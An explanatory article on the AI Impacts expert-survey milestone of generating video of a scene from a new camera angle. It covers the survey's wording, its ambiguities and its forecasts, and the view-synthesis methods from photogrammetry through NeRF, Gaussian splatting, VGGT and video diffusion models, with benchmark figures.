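# Generating video of a scene from a new angle: the AI Impacts survey milestone

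## What the survey asked and what researchers forecast

Generating video of a scene from a new angle is a problem in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images. Given film of a scene shot along one camera path, a system has to produce the film that a camera on another path would have recorded. In a widely cited series of surveys, AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach this milestone and a few dozen others. It ran the first survey in 2016 with academic collaborators and repeated it in 2022 and 2023.

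### The wording

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) contains the full question. From a "short video of a scene", the system must build a 3D model good enough to produce a "realistic video of the same scene" from "a substantially different angle". For example, it would make "a short video of walking through a house" from footage "taking a very different path through the house".

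Respondents were asked when this task would be feasible, not when somebody would do it. A task counts as feasible once "one of the best resourced labs" could build a system to do it "in less than a year if they chose to", and respondents had to ignore whether any lab would choose to. The milestone can therefore be met before a working system exists. A convincing demonstration shows that the task is feasible and probably was some months earlier, but a lack of demonstrations is much weaker evidence that it isn't. The definition also sets no limit on cost or computing time, so a system that needs a day per clip would qualify. Nor does it specify a success rate, which is a bigger problem because a system may handle a tidy living room and fail on a hallway full of mirrors.

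The task description also has gaps, starting with the input. A "short video" presumably means footage from one camera, with no depth sensor, floor plan or record of where the camera stood. The description doesn't say how short the video is. Five seconds would be enough for a statue, but walking through a house takes longer, so the house example only makes sense if "short" can mean a minute or so. A minute of walking footage shows far more of a scene than a five-second clip.

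The requirement for a 3D model can be read strictly or loosely. On the strict reading, the system must produce a model that someone could inspect separately from the video, such as a mesh of triangles or a cloud of points. On the loose reading, it only has to know enough about the layout of the scene, in whatever form, to get the new video right. The strict reading is closer to the text, in which the model comes first and the video second. But the only test for the model is that it be good enough for the video, so a system that gets the video right without a separate model has achieved the model's purpose. The researchers' own short labels for the task support different readings. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) uses "Generate Video from New Direction", which doesn't mention a model, while *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace,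 Stewart and colleagues, 2024) uses a label that begins "Create a 3D model and realistic video".

"Realistic" could mean that the video looks like real footage, or that it matches what a real camera would have filmed. A video of a kitchen could look real but have the window on the wrong wall. The words "the same scene" seem to require at least a partial match with what a camera would have filmed. The survey's task on reading text aloud requires a recording that "can't be distinguished from a voice actor, by an expert listener". This question doesn't specify a judge or a comparable test, so anyone grading the milestone has to supply a standard.

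Nobody specified how many degrees count as a "substantially different angle" either. The threshold surely lies somewhere between shifting the camera by a hand's breadth and walking round to the far side of the table. The size of the move matters because moving the camera further brings into view more surfaces that the first camera didn't capture.

The hardest ambiguity is how to treat unseen regions, the parts of a new view that appear nowhere in the input clip. If the new path enters a bedroom whose door stayed shut, no system or person could know what is inside, so the question cannot sensibly require the true contents. It might require an invented bedroom that looks right, or it might not cover such rooms at all. The second reading fits "the same scene" better, since an invented bedroom is not part of what was filmed. But even in rooms the clip did cover, a very different path will reveal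 unseen regions, such as the back of the sofa and the inside of an alcove. Every reading therefore requires the system to fill in some of the scene, though the readings differ on how much.

It is also unclear whether the system must handle moving people. In an empty house, nothing moves between frames, so a system can combine information from all of them. A child running across the room is in a different place in each frame, and a single camera records each moment from only one side. The phrase "a scene" covers the child, but the house example doesn't require one, and it would be odd for the designers to pick an example that falls short of their own question. Handling static scenes therefore seems sufficient, though a system limited to them would exclude much of what people film.

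### View synthesis, camera pose and PSNR

Researchers usually call the core of this milestone view synthesis, which means producing an image of a scene from a camera position where nobody took a picture. A video from a new angle is a sequence of such images along a path, and the images must also be consistent from frame to frame.

A camera pose is the position and direction of the camera when it took a frame. Six numbers describe it, three for position and three for rotation. Most methods need the pose of each input frame to work out where objects stand, because seeing the same chair from two known places lets them calculate its distance. The system also needs the poses along the new camera path to draw the new video. An ordinary video file does not contain the input poses, so software has to recover them from the pictures. Many view synthesis experiments start with these poses already recovered,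 so it is fair to ask of any result whether the poses came with the data.

The common way to score view synthesis is to hold back some real frames, have the system draw the scene from those same poses, and compare. The most frequent measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. It starts from the mean squared error (MSE): for every pixel and colour channel, take the difference between the drawn value and the real one, square it, and average the squares. With pixel values running from 0 to 1,

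PSNR = 10·log10(1/MSE),

in decibels. An MSE of 0.002 gives 10·log10(500), or about 27 dB. In that case a typical pixel is off by about 4.5% of the full range, the square root of 0.002. Halving the MSE adds 3 dB, and cutting it tenfold adds 10 dB.

PSNR measures how closely a generated video matches the real one, pixel by pixel. This suits regions the original clip showed but can be misleading for regions it didn't. If the clip never showed a wall, a system that generates a plausible but wrong painting on it may score worse than one that fills in a blurry grey, although a viewer would find the version with the painting more realistic.

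### The 2016 forecasts

Grace and colleagues wrote to researchers who had published papers at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the main venues in machine learning. Of those contacted, 352 (21%) responded between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The survey had 32 tasks of this kind and each person saw a random four, so only 42 people gave forecasts for this one.

Those people answered one of two versions of the question. The fixed-probabilities framing asked in how many years the task would have a given chance of being feasible, and the fixed-years framing asked for the chance by a given year. AI Impacts gives the median answers to both:

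| Question | Median answers | In calendar terms |
|---|---|---|
| How many years until the chance is 10%, 50%, 90%? | 5, 10 and 20 years | 2021, 2026 and 2036 |
| How likely within 10, 20, 50 years? | 50%, 70% and 99% | by 2026, 2036 and 2066 |

Answers to the two versions should fall on the same curve. Here they agree at ten years, but after twenty years one group put the chance at 90% and the other at 70%. Across the whole survey, the fixed-years framing tended to produce later forecasts. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which framing is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight.

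The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI could do the task within 11.6 years of mid-2016, or by around the start of 2028. Eight of the 32 tasks had later forecasts. The closest forecasts were 11.4 years for composing a song good enough for the US Top 40 and 11.8 years for a two-legged robot beating the fastest human runners over five kilometres of city streets. So researchers in 2016 regarded this as one of the harder tasks on the list, though much easier than publishable mathematics research, which had a forecast of 43.4 years.

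### Why 10 years became 11.6

To combine the answers, Grace and colleagues treated each person's three replies as points on a curve showing how the chance rises with time. They used least squares to find the gamma curve that ran closest to all three points. Gamma curves, a standard tool for modelling waiting times, climb from zero towards 100%. The shape parameter governs how long the curve stays low before climbing, and the scale parameter stretches it along the time axis. The researchers then averaged everyone's curves and found the year in which the average crossed 50%. They label this year the "median" in their table, which AI Impacts reads as the halfway point of the averaged curve, not the middle respondent's answer.

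The median answer and the year when the averaged curve reaches 50% can differ quite a bit. Suppose three respondents put the 50% point at 8, 10 and 40 years, each with a gamma curve of shape 4. The median answer is 10 years. At year ten, their curves are at about 67%, 50% and 1%, which average about 40%, and the one sceptic delays the averaged curve from reaching 50% until a little after year twelve. Something similar probably happened with the 42 real respondents, whose median answers in both framings pointed to ten years.

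Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) later combined forecasts differently in *Forecasting AI Progress*. They took the median of everyone's shape parameters and the median of their scale parameters, partly because outliers affect the result less. They also note that both methods share a limitation: a gamma curve always reaches 100% eventually, so it cannot represent the view that the milestone may never happen.

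How surprising would an early arrival have been? A single gamma curve gives a feel for it, as an illustration and not as a survey result. Take shape 4 and scale 2.72 years. The chance after t years is then

1 − e^(−x)·(1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6), where x = t/2.72.

This curve reaches 10% at 4.7 years, 50% at 10 years and 90% at 18.2 years, which roughly fits the fixed-probabilities medians of 5, 10 and 20 years. It gives a probability of about 6% by mid-2020. Neural radiance fields, a method that fits a neural network to a single scene, appeared that year. The curve gives about 26% by mid-2023, the year people began to grade the 2016 forecasts in earnest, as in AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*. It gives 54% by the end of 2026.

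The early percentages are somewhat doubtful because the other framing implies quite different ones. A gamma curve with shape 1 and scale 14.4 years gives 50%, 75% and 97% at 10, 20 and 50 years, close to the fixed-years medians of 50%, 70% and 99%. This curve, again only an illustration, gives a 24% chance of arrival by mid-2020, compared with about 6% on the first curve, and a 38% chance by mid-2023. The earliest year in the fixed-years question was 2026, so the percentages before then come from the assumed form of the curve. By the end of 2026, the first curve gives 54% and the second gives 52%.

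### The later rounds

Zhang and colleagues surveyed a similar population in late 2019 but did not include this task in their list of milestones. That is unfortunate, because a 2019 forecast would have recorded researchers' opinions just before neural radiance fields were introduced. For the tasks it kept, the 2019 survey replaced "feasible" with "achieved and made public" so that outsiders could more easily tell whether a forecast had come true.

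AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated the question that summer, along with almost all the others from 2016. It again went to researchers who had recently published at the same two conferences, one of them since renamed NeurIPS. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) kept the wording of this task but widened the pool to six publication venues. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers responded, 15% of those contacted. Each task received around 250 estimates, compared with 42 in 2016.

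In their paper on the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues name six tasks that respondents expected to take longer than ten years, among them wiring a new house and replicating a machine-learning paper. Generating video from a new angle is not one of the six, so its 50% date is no later than 2033. The 50% answers for this task were also about 1.9 years earlier in 2023 than in 2022 (interval 0.15 to 3.65 years, p = 0.037). That result alone would be weak evidence, since one or two of 32 tests should reach this level by chance. But seven of the 32 tasks cleared the usual 5% threshold, all in the same direction, and the average task moved one year earlier, so some real shift in opinion seems likely.

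All three rounds drew respondents from general machine-learning and AI venues, not from the specialist computer vision and graphics conferences where much of the work on view synthesis appears. Most respondents were therefore making forecasts about a neighbouring field, and some may not have known how much progress it had already made with static scenes.

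## Building a 3D model from the clip and rendering a new path

Suppose someone films a one-minute walk through a flat on a phone at 30 frames a second. The usual procedure is to pick some of the frames, work out where the camera was for each, fit a 3D model to them, and render that model from a new camera path. The clip has 1,800 frames, but at walking pace the camera moves only about four centimetres between one frame and the next, so most add little. Keeping the sharpest two or three from each second leaves 120 to 180. Keeping far fewer would cause problems because the later steps need each part of a room to appear in several frames.

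### Recovering the camera poses

Structure from motion is the standard way to get camera poses from ordinary pictures. The software finds distinctive points, such as the corner of a picture frame, and matches them between video frames. With enough matches between two frames, it can calculate how the camera moved from one to the other. It can then triangulate each point by finding where the lines of sight from the two camera positions cross. Further frames are added one at a time.

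Small errors build up along the way. To correct them, the software runs bundle adjustment, which shifts all the cameras and points together to minimise

E = Σ ‖xᵢⱼ − π(Cᵢ, Xⱼ)‖².

Here xᵢⱼ is the place in frame i where the software found point j, and π(Cᵢ, Xⱼ) is where that point should appear given the current estimates of the camera and the point's 3D position. The result is a camera pose for each frame and a sparse cloud of 3D points. The scale is arbitrary, since a film of a perfect doll's house would look the same as a film of the real house, but the new camera path can use the same units.

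COLMAP, which Johannes Schönberger and Jan-Michael Frahm introduced in 2016, the year of the first survey, became the usual tool for this step. It needs points it can match between frames, but a blank white wall has none and motion blur can erase them elsewhere. If the phone swings quickly past such a wall, the software may discard those frames or split the flat into pieces whose relative positions it can't determine, leaving a room out of the new video. A wrong camera pose can be worse than a missing one, because the 3D model is then fitted to a frame as if it had been taken from somewhere else, which makes edges doubled or blurry.

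### Photogrammetry in 2016

By 2016, photogrammetry, the craft of measuring objects from photographs, could already build a dense surface from photos whose camera positions and orientations were known. Its main tool, multi-view stereo, compares small patches across the photos to estimate depth almost everywhere. The software then uses the surface to project the original photos into the new view and blend them. This worked well for a stone statue under even light, so the 3D modeling that the milestone requires was already partly possible when the first survey respondents made their forecasts.

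Realism was the weak point. In *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering*, Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues (2023) call the older results excellent in many cases, but note that these methods typically couldn't recover when the stereo step missed a surface or produced one that didn't exist. Featureless areas, shiny areas and thin structures were hard to reconstruct, and an ordinary flat has many of them. White walls had ragged holes, and chair legs disappeared or fused together. The software painted glare onto tabletops, so it stayed in place when the viewer moved, whereas real glare shifts.

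### Neural radiance fields

*NeRF* (Mildenhall, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) represents a scene as a kind of coloured fog, thick where there are objects and absent where there is air, instead of using explicit surfaces. It stores the fog in a small neural network, which takes a point in space and a viewing direction and outputs the density and colour there. Density depends only on the point, so the shape of the scene is the same from every side. Colour also depends on direction, so a highlight can slide across a table as the camera moves.

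To draw one pixel, the program follows a ray from the camera through that pixel and queries the network at points along it. It takes 64 samples spread over the whole ray, then 128 more where the first ones found something. A sample of density σᵢ that stands for a stretch of length δᵢ has the opacity

αᵢ = 1 − e^(−σᵢδᵢ),

and the colour of the pixel is

C = Σ Tᵢ·αᵢ·cᵢ, where Tᵢ = (1 − α₁)·(1 − α₂)·…·(1 − αᵢ₋₁).

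Tᵢ is the share of light that gets past everything in front of sample i. With three samples of opacity 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the sum works out as follows:

| Sample, nearest first | Opacity α | Share getting through, T | Weight T·α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Background | | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The third sample is nearly solid but counts for less than the second, because the samples in front of it block 60% of its light. If the samples have brightness 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and the background is white, the pixel's brightness is 0.18 + 0.2 + 0.036 + 0.04 = 0.456.

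Training compares the rendered pixels with the real ones. If the photo has 0.6 at that spot, the squared error is about 0.02, and calculus shows how to adjust each density and colour to reduce it. Making the first sample more opaque would help here, since it is bright and covers darker ones. One pixel isn't enough to locate the surface, because many arrangements of fog produce the same colour. But rays from other camera positions pass through the same points at different angles, and few arrangements produce the right colour for every ray. The method therefore needs the camera to move enough to view each surface from several directions.

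On eight computer-generated objects, with 100 input images each and exact camera poses, the method scored a PSNR (a pixel-by-pixel measure of similarity to the true image) of 31.01 dB. The score fell to 29.79 dB with 50 images and 27.78 dB with 25. Mildenhall and colleagues also tested the method on eight real scenes that they or earlier researchers had captured with a handheld phone. With poses estimated by COLMAP, it scored 26.50 dB. Fitting one scene took one to two days on a single graphics chip. Rendering a frame took about 30 seconds, so ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second would take about two and a half hours.

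That slowness doesn't count against the milestone, which has no limit on computing time. The camera positions are a bigger problem. The real scenes had 20 to 62 pictures each, all facing roughly the same way, and the test pictures were every eighth one from the same set. The 2020 results were realistic, but they showed the scenes from positions close to the original ones, and the milestone requires a substantially different angle.

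### Gaussian splatting

Kerbl and colleagues kept the compositing sum but replaced the network with a list of soft 3D blobs called Gaussians, each densest at its centre. Each Gaussian stores a position, an opacity, and coefficients that make its colour vary with viewing direction. It also stores three lengths and a rotation that set its shape and orientation, so a long, thin Gaussian can line up with a cable and a flat one with a wall. Their scenes each used one to five million Gaussians.

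A matrix describes the shape of each blob, Σ = R·S·Sᵀ·Rᵀ, where S holds the three lengths and R the rotation. To draw the blob, the program projects it onto the image:

Σ′ = J·W·Σ·Wᵀ·Jᵀ.

W converts to the camera's coordinates, and J approximates the effect of perspective around the blob. Dropping the third row and column of Σ′ leaves a matrix that describes a flat ellipse on the screen. The blob's opacity at a given pixel is its stored opacity times the height of the ellipse's bell curve there. The program divides the screen into tiles of 16 by 16 pixels, sorts the blobs in each tile by distance, and adds up their colours from front to back with the same weights as in the table above.

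Fitting starts from the sparse points that structure from motion produced. At each step, the program draws a training view, compares it with the photo and adjusts the blobs. Every 100 steps, it also adds and deletes blobs. If the error is still very sensitive to a blob's position, the region probably needs more detail, so the program copies the blob if it is small and replaces it with two smaller ones if it is large. It deletes blobs that have become almost transparent. Every 3,000 steps, it resets all opacities to nearly zero. Further fitting makes the blobs that help reproduce the photos opaque again, and the program deletes the rest.

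The speed comes from doing far less work per frame. A neural radiance field needs 150 to 200 million network queries for one image, many of them in empty air. Splatting needs none, and empty air contains no blobs. Kerbl and colleagues compared their method with mip-NeRF 360, then the most accurate radiance field, and Instant NGP, a fast variant that stores much of the scene in a grid. On mip-NeRF 360's own benchmark of indoor and outdoor scenes, they report:

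| Method | PSNR | Fitting time | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mip-NeRF 360 | 27.69 dB | 48 hours | 0.06 |
| Instant NGP, larger version | 25.59 dB | 7.5 minutes | 9.4 |
| Gaussian splatting, short run | 25.60 dB | 6.4 minutes | 160 |
| Gaussian splatting, full run | 27.21 dB | 41.6 minutes | 134 |

Gaussian splatting scored about half a decibel lower than mip-NeRF 360 here, but matched or beat it on two other sets of real scenes. For the milestone, the form of the model matters more than the frame rate. The strict reading of "3D model" requires something a person can open and inspect separately from any video, and a list of blobs meets that requirement.

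### Floaters, streaks and holes

The test photos in these comparisons are again every eighth picture of the capture, so they lie between views that the model has fitted. Other faults appear further from the original path.

Floaters are specks or wisps that hang in mid-air, often close to where an input camera stood. A speck just in front of one camera covers part of that frame and may appear in no other, so the fitting process can use it to account for a reflection or a change in exposure that the model can't reproduce properly. The speck is hard to notice from the original path, but from the side it is visible in the middle of the room. *Zip-NeRF* (Barron, Mildenhall and colleagues, 2023) reduced floaters by penalising stray density near the camera more heavily. This significantly improved the videos but hardly changed the test scores, because floaters add little to the error on still images.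 PSNR on held-out photos can therefore miss a fault that any viewer of the video would notice.

Streaks come instead from blobs that are much too long in the direction the original camera was facing. The extra length doesn't change the picture from that camera, but it becomes visible from the side and can make a wall look smeared. Kerbl and colleagues show coarse, blotchy results in views that overlap little with the training photos, where mip-NeRF 360 also produces artefacts. Kerbl and colleagues also report popping, where large blobs suddenly swap places in the sorting order as the camera moves, making a patch of the image flicker.

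The fit may also get a surface's basic colour wrong if the photos show it from only some directions. This is likely with video from a single walk through a flat, which shows most surfaces from one side. Kerbl and colleagues reduced the problem by fitting plain colours first, then adding, in stages, the way colour changes with viewing direction.

The 3D model also has holes where the clip doesn't show the scene. If no frame shows the floor behind a sofa, the new video has a gap, a flat background colour or a grey haze there. Better fitting can't fill these holes, so the system needs a generative model to invent the missing parts.

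### A whole house

The survey's example was a walk through a house, and by 2023 Zip-NeRF could produce a video of one. It combines the accuracy of mip-NeRF 360 with the grid of Instant NGP. On the same benchmark, Zip-NeRF scored 28.54 dB, against 27.57 dB for mip-NeRF 360 in Barron and colleagues' own run. Fitting took 0.89 hours on eight graphics chips, compared with almost 22 hours for mip-NeRF 360, and each frame took 0.9 seconds to draw. Barron and colleagues also released videos of larger places. The Decoder's *zip nerf is another step towards a digital time machine* describes one that covers an entire house and its garden.

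*SMERF* (2023), which presents a faster way to draw such scenes, reports measurements on four of these large captures. Zip-NeRF scored 27.37 dB. Gaussian splatting scored 25.50 dB, even though its developers helped tune it for the test. SMERF's method came within 0.1 dB of Zip-NeRF while drawing about 200 frames a second.

Each of the four captures took 1,000 to 2,000 photographs, which together contain far more information than the 1,800 frames in a one-minute clip. The photographers used a fisheye lens that takes in half of the surroundings in every shot, roughly six times the area that a typical phone lens covers. They could also stop in each room and photograph it from many positions, while someone filming a walk passes most corners once, and neighbouring frames are almost duplicates. These results are strong evidence that realistic video of a house along a new path was possible in 2023,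 but weak evidence about the milestone as a whole, because the input was much richer than a short video.

### Feed-forward reconstruction

All of these methods start from scratch with each scene and use no information about what rooms usually look like, which is a serious handicap when there is little input. Feed-forward reconstruction instead uses a network already trained on many scenes to predict the geometry of a new one in a single pass. Much of the 2026 work builds on one such network, *VGGT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It takes one to several hundred images, without camera poses, and returns the camera's pose and field of view for each frame, along with the depth and 3D position of each pixel.

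VGGT is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with about 1.2 billion parameters. It cuts each frame into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and adds one list per frame to hold information about the camera. Its layers alternate between sharing information within each frame and sharing it across all frames. Small output modules convert the camera lists into poses and the patch lists into depth maps. Wang and colleagues trained it for nine days on 64 graphics chips, using real and synthetic scenes with known geometry.

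The test of camera poses used ten random frames from each scene of RealEstate10K, a collection of property videos that none of the compared methods had trained on. The score, out of 100, combines errors in the camera's rotation and direction of movement, with tolerances up to 30 degrees. VGGT scored 85.3 in about 0.2 seconds, compared with 45.2 in about 15 seconds for COLMAP with a learned point matcher. Adding bundle adjustment to VGGT's predictions raised its score to 93.5 and its time to 1.8 seconds.

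The size of that lead depends partly on the test. Ten scattered frames leave little overlap for matching, and COLMAP would do better with 150 frames from a steady walk. The test's error tolerance is also generous. In an image 1,000 pixels wide with a 60-degree view, a rotation error of one degree shifts everything by about 17 pixels, which is enough to ruin fine detail. *HETA++* (2026) rates feed-forward networks below geometry-based methods for accuracy and global consistency, though it is not a neutral source because it presents a new structure-from-motion method. VGGT's own gain from bundle adjustment supports this rating. It is probably best to use the network for the first estimate and then refine it with geometry.

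The network helps with blank walls and sparse views, where point matching fails. Wang and colleagues show plausible reconstructions of a scene with almost uniform texture and of another from two photos that don't overlap, though these are chosen examples. Accuracy drops when the camera rotates to extreme angles, and the method fails when objects in the scene deform substantially.

Long clips are also harder to process. The main part of VGGT takes 0.14 seconds for 10 frames but 8.75 seconds and 41 gigabytes of memory for 200, because it compares all frames with one another and the computation this requires grows with the square of their number (*VGGT-Bridge*, 2026). At that rate, 2,000 frames, or about a minute of video with every frame kept, would take about 15 minutes if they fitted in memory. *BlazeVGGT* (2026) reports a 13-fold speed-up at that length without retraining, which would reduce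 the time to about a minute. Other systems cut the footage into sections and align the results, and *FFVO* (2026) describes two that reach kilometre scale this way. When the alignment drifts, a straight corridor appears bent, or a wall that the camera passed twice appears as two walls slightly apart.

VGGT-Ω may be the most notable successor of 2026 in terms of quality. *Argus* (2026), a paper on panoramic reconstruction, credits it with the first empirical confirmation of a scaling law for these networks, meaning that accuracy improves predictably as researchers scale them up. If that holds, a well-resourced lab could get better geometry by using more computing power, which matters for the survey's definition of feasible.

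The program still has to render a video from the depth maps and poses. If it draws the predicted points directly, gaps open between them as the camera moves closer. A second network can instead turn the frames and poses into Gaussians, also in one pass, but both networks must use the same scale. *Frame-Consistent Feed-Forward 3D Gaussian Splatting from Sparse Unposed Images* (2026) identifies a scale mismatch as one source of error, because VGGT gives camera movements in its own internal units and the Gaussian network may have been trained on different ones. When the units differ, Gaussians from different frames don't line up, and objects can appear twice.

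A network can also produce the new view without building an explicit 3D model. Wang and colleagues retrained VGGT to output a new image from four pictures of an object, without their camera poses. It scored 30.41 dB, against 31.71 dB for a specialised network that had the poses and more training data. These were small images of single objects, which are far easier than a flat, and such a system meets the milestone only on the loose reading of "3D model". *VG3R* (2026) instead starts from Wan2.1, a network built to generate video, and adapts it to recover depth and camera poses from a clip. This suggests that training a network to generate footage also gives it usable information about the layout of a scene.

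## Filling in what the clip never showed

The holes in a 3D model can grow quickly as the new camera path moves away from the old one. Suppose a camera stands two metres from an armchair one metre wide, with a wall two metres behind the chair. The chair hides a strip of wall two metres wide, and moving the camera one metre sideways reveals half of that strip.

The clip limits where these hidden surfaces can be but gives few clues to their colour or texture. People can still guess well because they have seen many other sofas and walls. A system also needs information from other scenes to fill the holes convincingly, which usually means training a network on a lot of video.

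### Video diffusion models and camera paths

A video diffusion model is a network that turns noise into video step by step. In training, the program compresses a real video into a block of numbers, z₀, and mixes it with random noise, ε:

z = (1 − τ)·ε + τ·z₀,

where τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean video). The network receives the mixture and has to predict z₀ − ε, the direction from the noise to the video. To generate a new video, the program starts from fresh noise and takes a few dozen small steps in the predicted directions. Different noise leads to a different video. The network can also take text, pictures or another video as input, which narrows down the result.

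A text instruction such as "pan left" is too vague to specify a new path through a flat, so developers give the network the camera path itself. *ReCamMaster* (Bai, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses twelve numbers per frame, nine for the camera's rotation and three for its position. *CAT3D* (Gao, Hołyński and colleagues, 2024) uses a map of rays, which gives the starting point and direction of the line of sight for each part of the image. Other systems render a rough 3D model along the new path and give the network the result as an approximate guide to what should appear where.

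Without such guidance, a video model may get the layout of a real place badly wrong. In *Generating 3D-Consistent Videos from Unposed Internet Photos*, Chou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used Luma Dream Machine, a commercial model, to generate camera movement between a few photographs of a landmark. At the Sacré-Cœur in Paris, the model turned a crowd and some stairs into a new building. At the Lincoln Memorial, it added a second statue.

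To fix this, they trained a video model on two extra tasks. In one, the model gets several photographs of a place and has to fill in another photograph of it that is 80% masked. In the other, it gets frames from a video and has to produce the 15 frames between each pair. The model learns from the photographs how a place looks from widely separated positions, and from the videos how a camera moves smoothly. Neither task needs camera poses, which is useful because structure from motion had succeeded on only about 80,000 of the 430,000 places in the photo collection.

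Viewers judged the new model more consistent than Luma in 60% of comparisons and preferred its camera motion in 74%. Given Luma's mistakes, 60% is a small lead. Luma's videos are sharp, and someone who doesn't know the landmark may not notice an extra building, so viewers' ratings are a poor test of whether a video matches the real place. The full model won at least 96% of comparisons against a version trained only on the video task, so the photographs clearly helped. The method is for static scenes and masks out people and vehicles.

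### Generating extra views, then fitting a 3D model

CAT3D generates the missing views. It takes one or more pictures with known camera poses, produces hundreds of images from other positions, and fits a neural radiance field to both the real and generated images. Any camera path can then be rendered from this one 3D model, so the back of a sofa looks the same each time the camera passes it.

The network handles only eight images at once, including the real ones. To produce more, the program groups nearby camera positions and generates each group from the closest real pictures. If there is only one real picture, it first generates seven widely spaced views and then uses them as references for the rest. This keeps distant parts of the scene roughly consistent. The program makes 80 views from one picture, or 480 to 960 from several.

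These views still disagree in small details. Ordinary fitting would blur the disagreements together, so Gao and colleagues added a training penalty based on general appearance instead of exact pixels. They also gave less weight to generated views far from any real picture, where the network has to guess more. The fit is otherwise that of Zip-NeRF, which makes the comparison with Zip-NeRF on real pictures alone informative. The PSNR scores in decibels are:

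| Scenes | Method | 3 pictures | 6 pictures | 9 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealEstate10K, property videos | Zip-NeRF | 20.77 | 27.34 | 31.56 |
| | CAT3D | 26.78 | 31.07 | 32.20 |
| CO3D, everyday objects | Zip-NeRF | 14.34 | 14.48 | 14.97 |
| | CAT3D | 20.57 | 22.79 | 23.58 |

On the property videos, the advantage shrinks from 6 dB with three pictures to 0.6 dB with nine, because nine real pictures cover most of what the test views show. On CO3D, where people filmed by walking around an object, the advantage is still almost 9 dB with nine pictures. Generated views therefore help most when the new camera position is far from the old ones, as the milestone requires. However, Gao and colleagues trained their network on data from both collections, so it may score somewhat lower on unfamiliar footage.

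CAT3D can finish a scene in as little as a minute, but its network handles images of only 512 by 512 pixels. Gao and colleagues also had to design different camera paths for different types of scene, because a path that passes through a table produces useless views. Planning such paths through a whole house would be harder. The method also assumes that nothing in the scene moves.

### Re-rendering the clip along a new path

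ReCamMaster takes a video and a new camera path and, without using a 3D model, produces a video of the same length with the same people making the same movements. The program splits both videos into small patches and places the patches of the original alongside those of the new one. The network's attention layers keep the new video consistent with the original solely by comparing these patches, and they can compare any patch with any other, across both videos and all frames.

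Bai and colleagues left the original camera path out of the network's input because software often estimates it poorly from real footage. The network has to infer the path from the pictures.

Training requires pairs of videos that show the same event from different cameras, which are expensive to film. Bai and colleagues instead rendered 136,000 videos in a game engine, using ten synchronised cameras in each of 13,600 scenes. To stop the network from copying the game-like look, they added noise to the input videos during training. For 40% of the training, they also hid all or nearly all of the input video, so that the network had to generate content itself. They report that hiding the input improved the network's handling of objects that the original video doesn't show.

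The model was trained at 384 by 672 pixels, well below the resolution of phone footage. It also doesn't produce a 3D model of the scene, which is a bigger drawback for the milestone. It generates a new video for each camera path, so two videos of the same flat may show the back of the same sofa differently.

GEN3C, a 2025 system from NVIDIA, adds a 3D cache, a cloud of coloured points that guides the video model. The program estimates the depth of each pixel, uses it to place the pixel in 3D, and draws the resulting points from the new camera positions. Surfaces shown in the clip appear in about the right place, with holes where the clip showed nothing. The video model then fills the holes and cleans up the rest. *MoCam* (2026) calls this general approach "render-then-inpaint". The cache can be inspected separately, but it is incomplete, since the filled-in parts may exist only in the output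 video.

A point cloud can also mislead the video model. If the clip shows only the front of a cupboard, the cloud has no points for the back. When the camera moves behind the cupboard, the program draws the front, as though the cupboard were transparent. *UniView* (2026) addresses this with a rendering method that accounts for which surfaces should block others, and it reports high-quality results for camera moves of up to 360 degrees. *Track2View* (2026) guides the video model with the paths of selected 3D points instead of a full cloud. On 400 videos, it reduced camera rotation errors by 30–65% and camera position errors by 61–72% compared with leading alternatives. *WorldForge V2* (2026) steers an existing video model without retraining it. In its comparisons, other methods more often produced flattened shapes, floating structures or implausible content in newly revealed areas. These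 faults were therefore still common in late 2026.

### Moving people and objects

CAT4D extended CAT3D's approach to scenes with movement, where the system must invent much more if there is only one camera. *World from Motion* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) now appears to have the strongest published results from one ordinary video. It combines re-rendering with a lasting 3D model.

World from Motion starts with an existing method that fits moving Gaussians, the soft blobs used in splatting, to the clip. Each Gaussian has a position and orientation that change over time. This first model typically has holes, blurry textures and wrong movements. The program renders it along the old and new camera paths, producing colours, opacity, depth, surface directions and 3D motion for each frame. A video diffusion model then uses these renderings and the original clip to produce a corrected video.

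To improve the 3D model, the program places virtual cameras along the original path and leaves them there for the whole clip. For example, if the phone passed the kitchen door three seconds into a one-minute clip, a virtual camera at the door covers the other 57 seconds. The program then refits the Gaussians to the real and generated videos, giving the generated ones less weight. On a standard test, one virtual camera raised the score by 0.6 dB, eight raised it by 1.1 dB, and sixteen gave no further gain.

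That test, DyCheck, compares the results with real footage from cameras that stood still elsewhere in the scene. When Zhu and colleagues started from a reconstruction method called WorldTree, they measured these PSNR scores:

| Output | Whole image | Parts that the clip shows at the same moment |
|---|---|---|
| WorldTree's 3D model | 17.08 dB | 19.28 dB |
| Video generated directly for the test camera | 18.79 dB | 19.63 dB |
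| Refitted 3D model | 17.57 dB | 20.06 dB |

The refitted model is the most accurate for what the clip shows, but the directly generated video is better over the whole image. This is probably because the virtual cameras are all on the original path, so they help little with surfaces hidden from every point on it, whereas direct generation can fill in whatever the test camera sees. Someone who wants a 3D model and a very different path would probably need to place virtual cameras further from the original path. Zhu and colleagues warn that the video model may struggle when the new path is extremely far from the old one, and that their method can't fix a first reconstruction that has failed completely.

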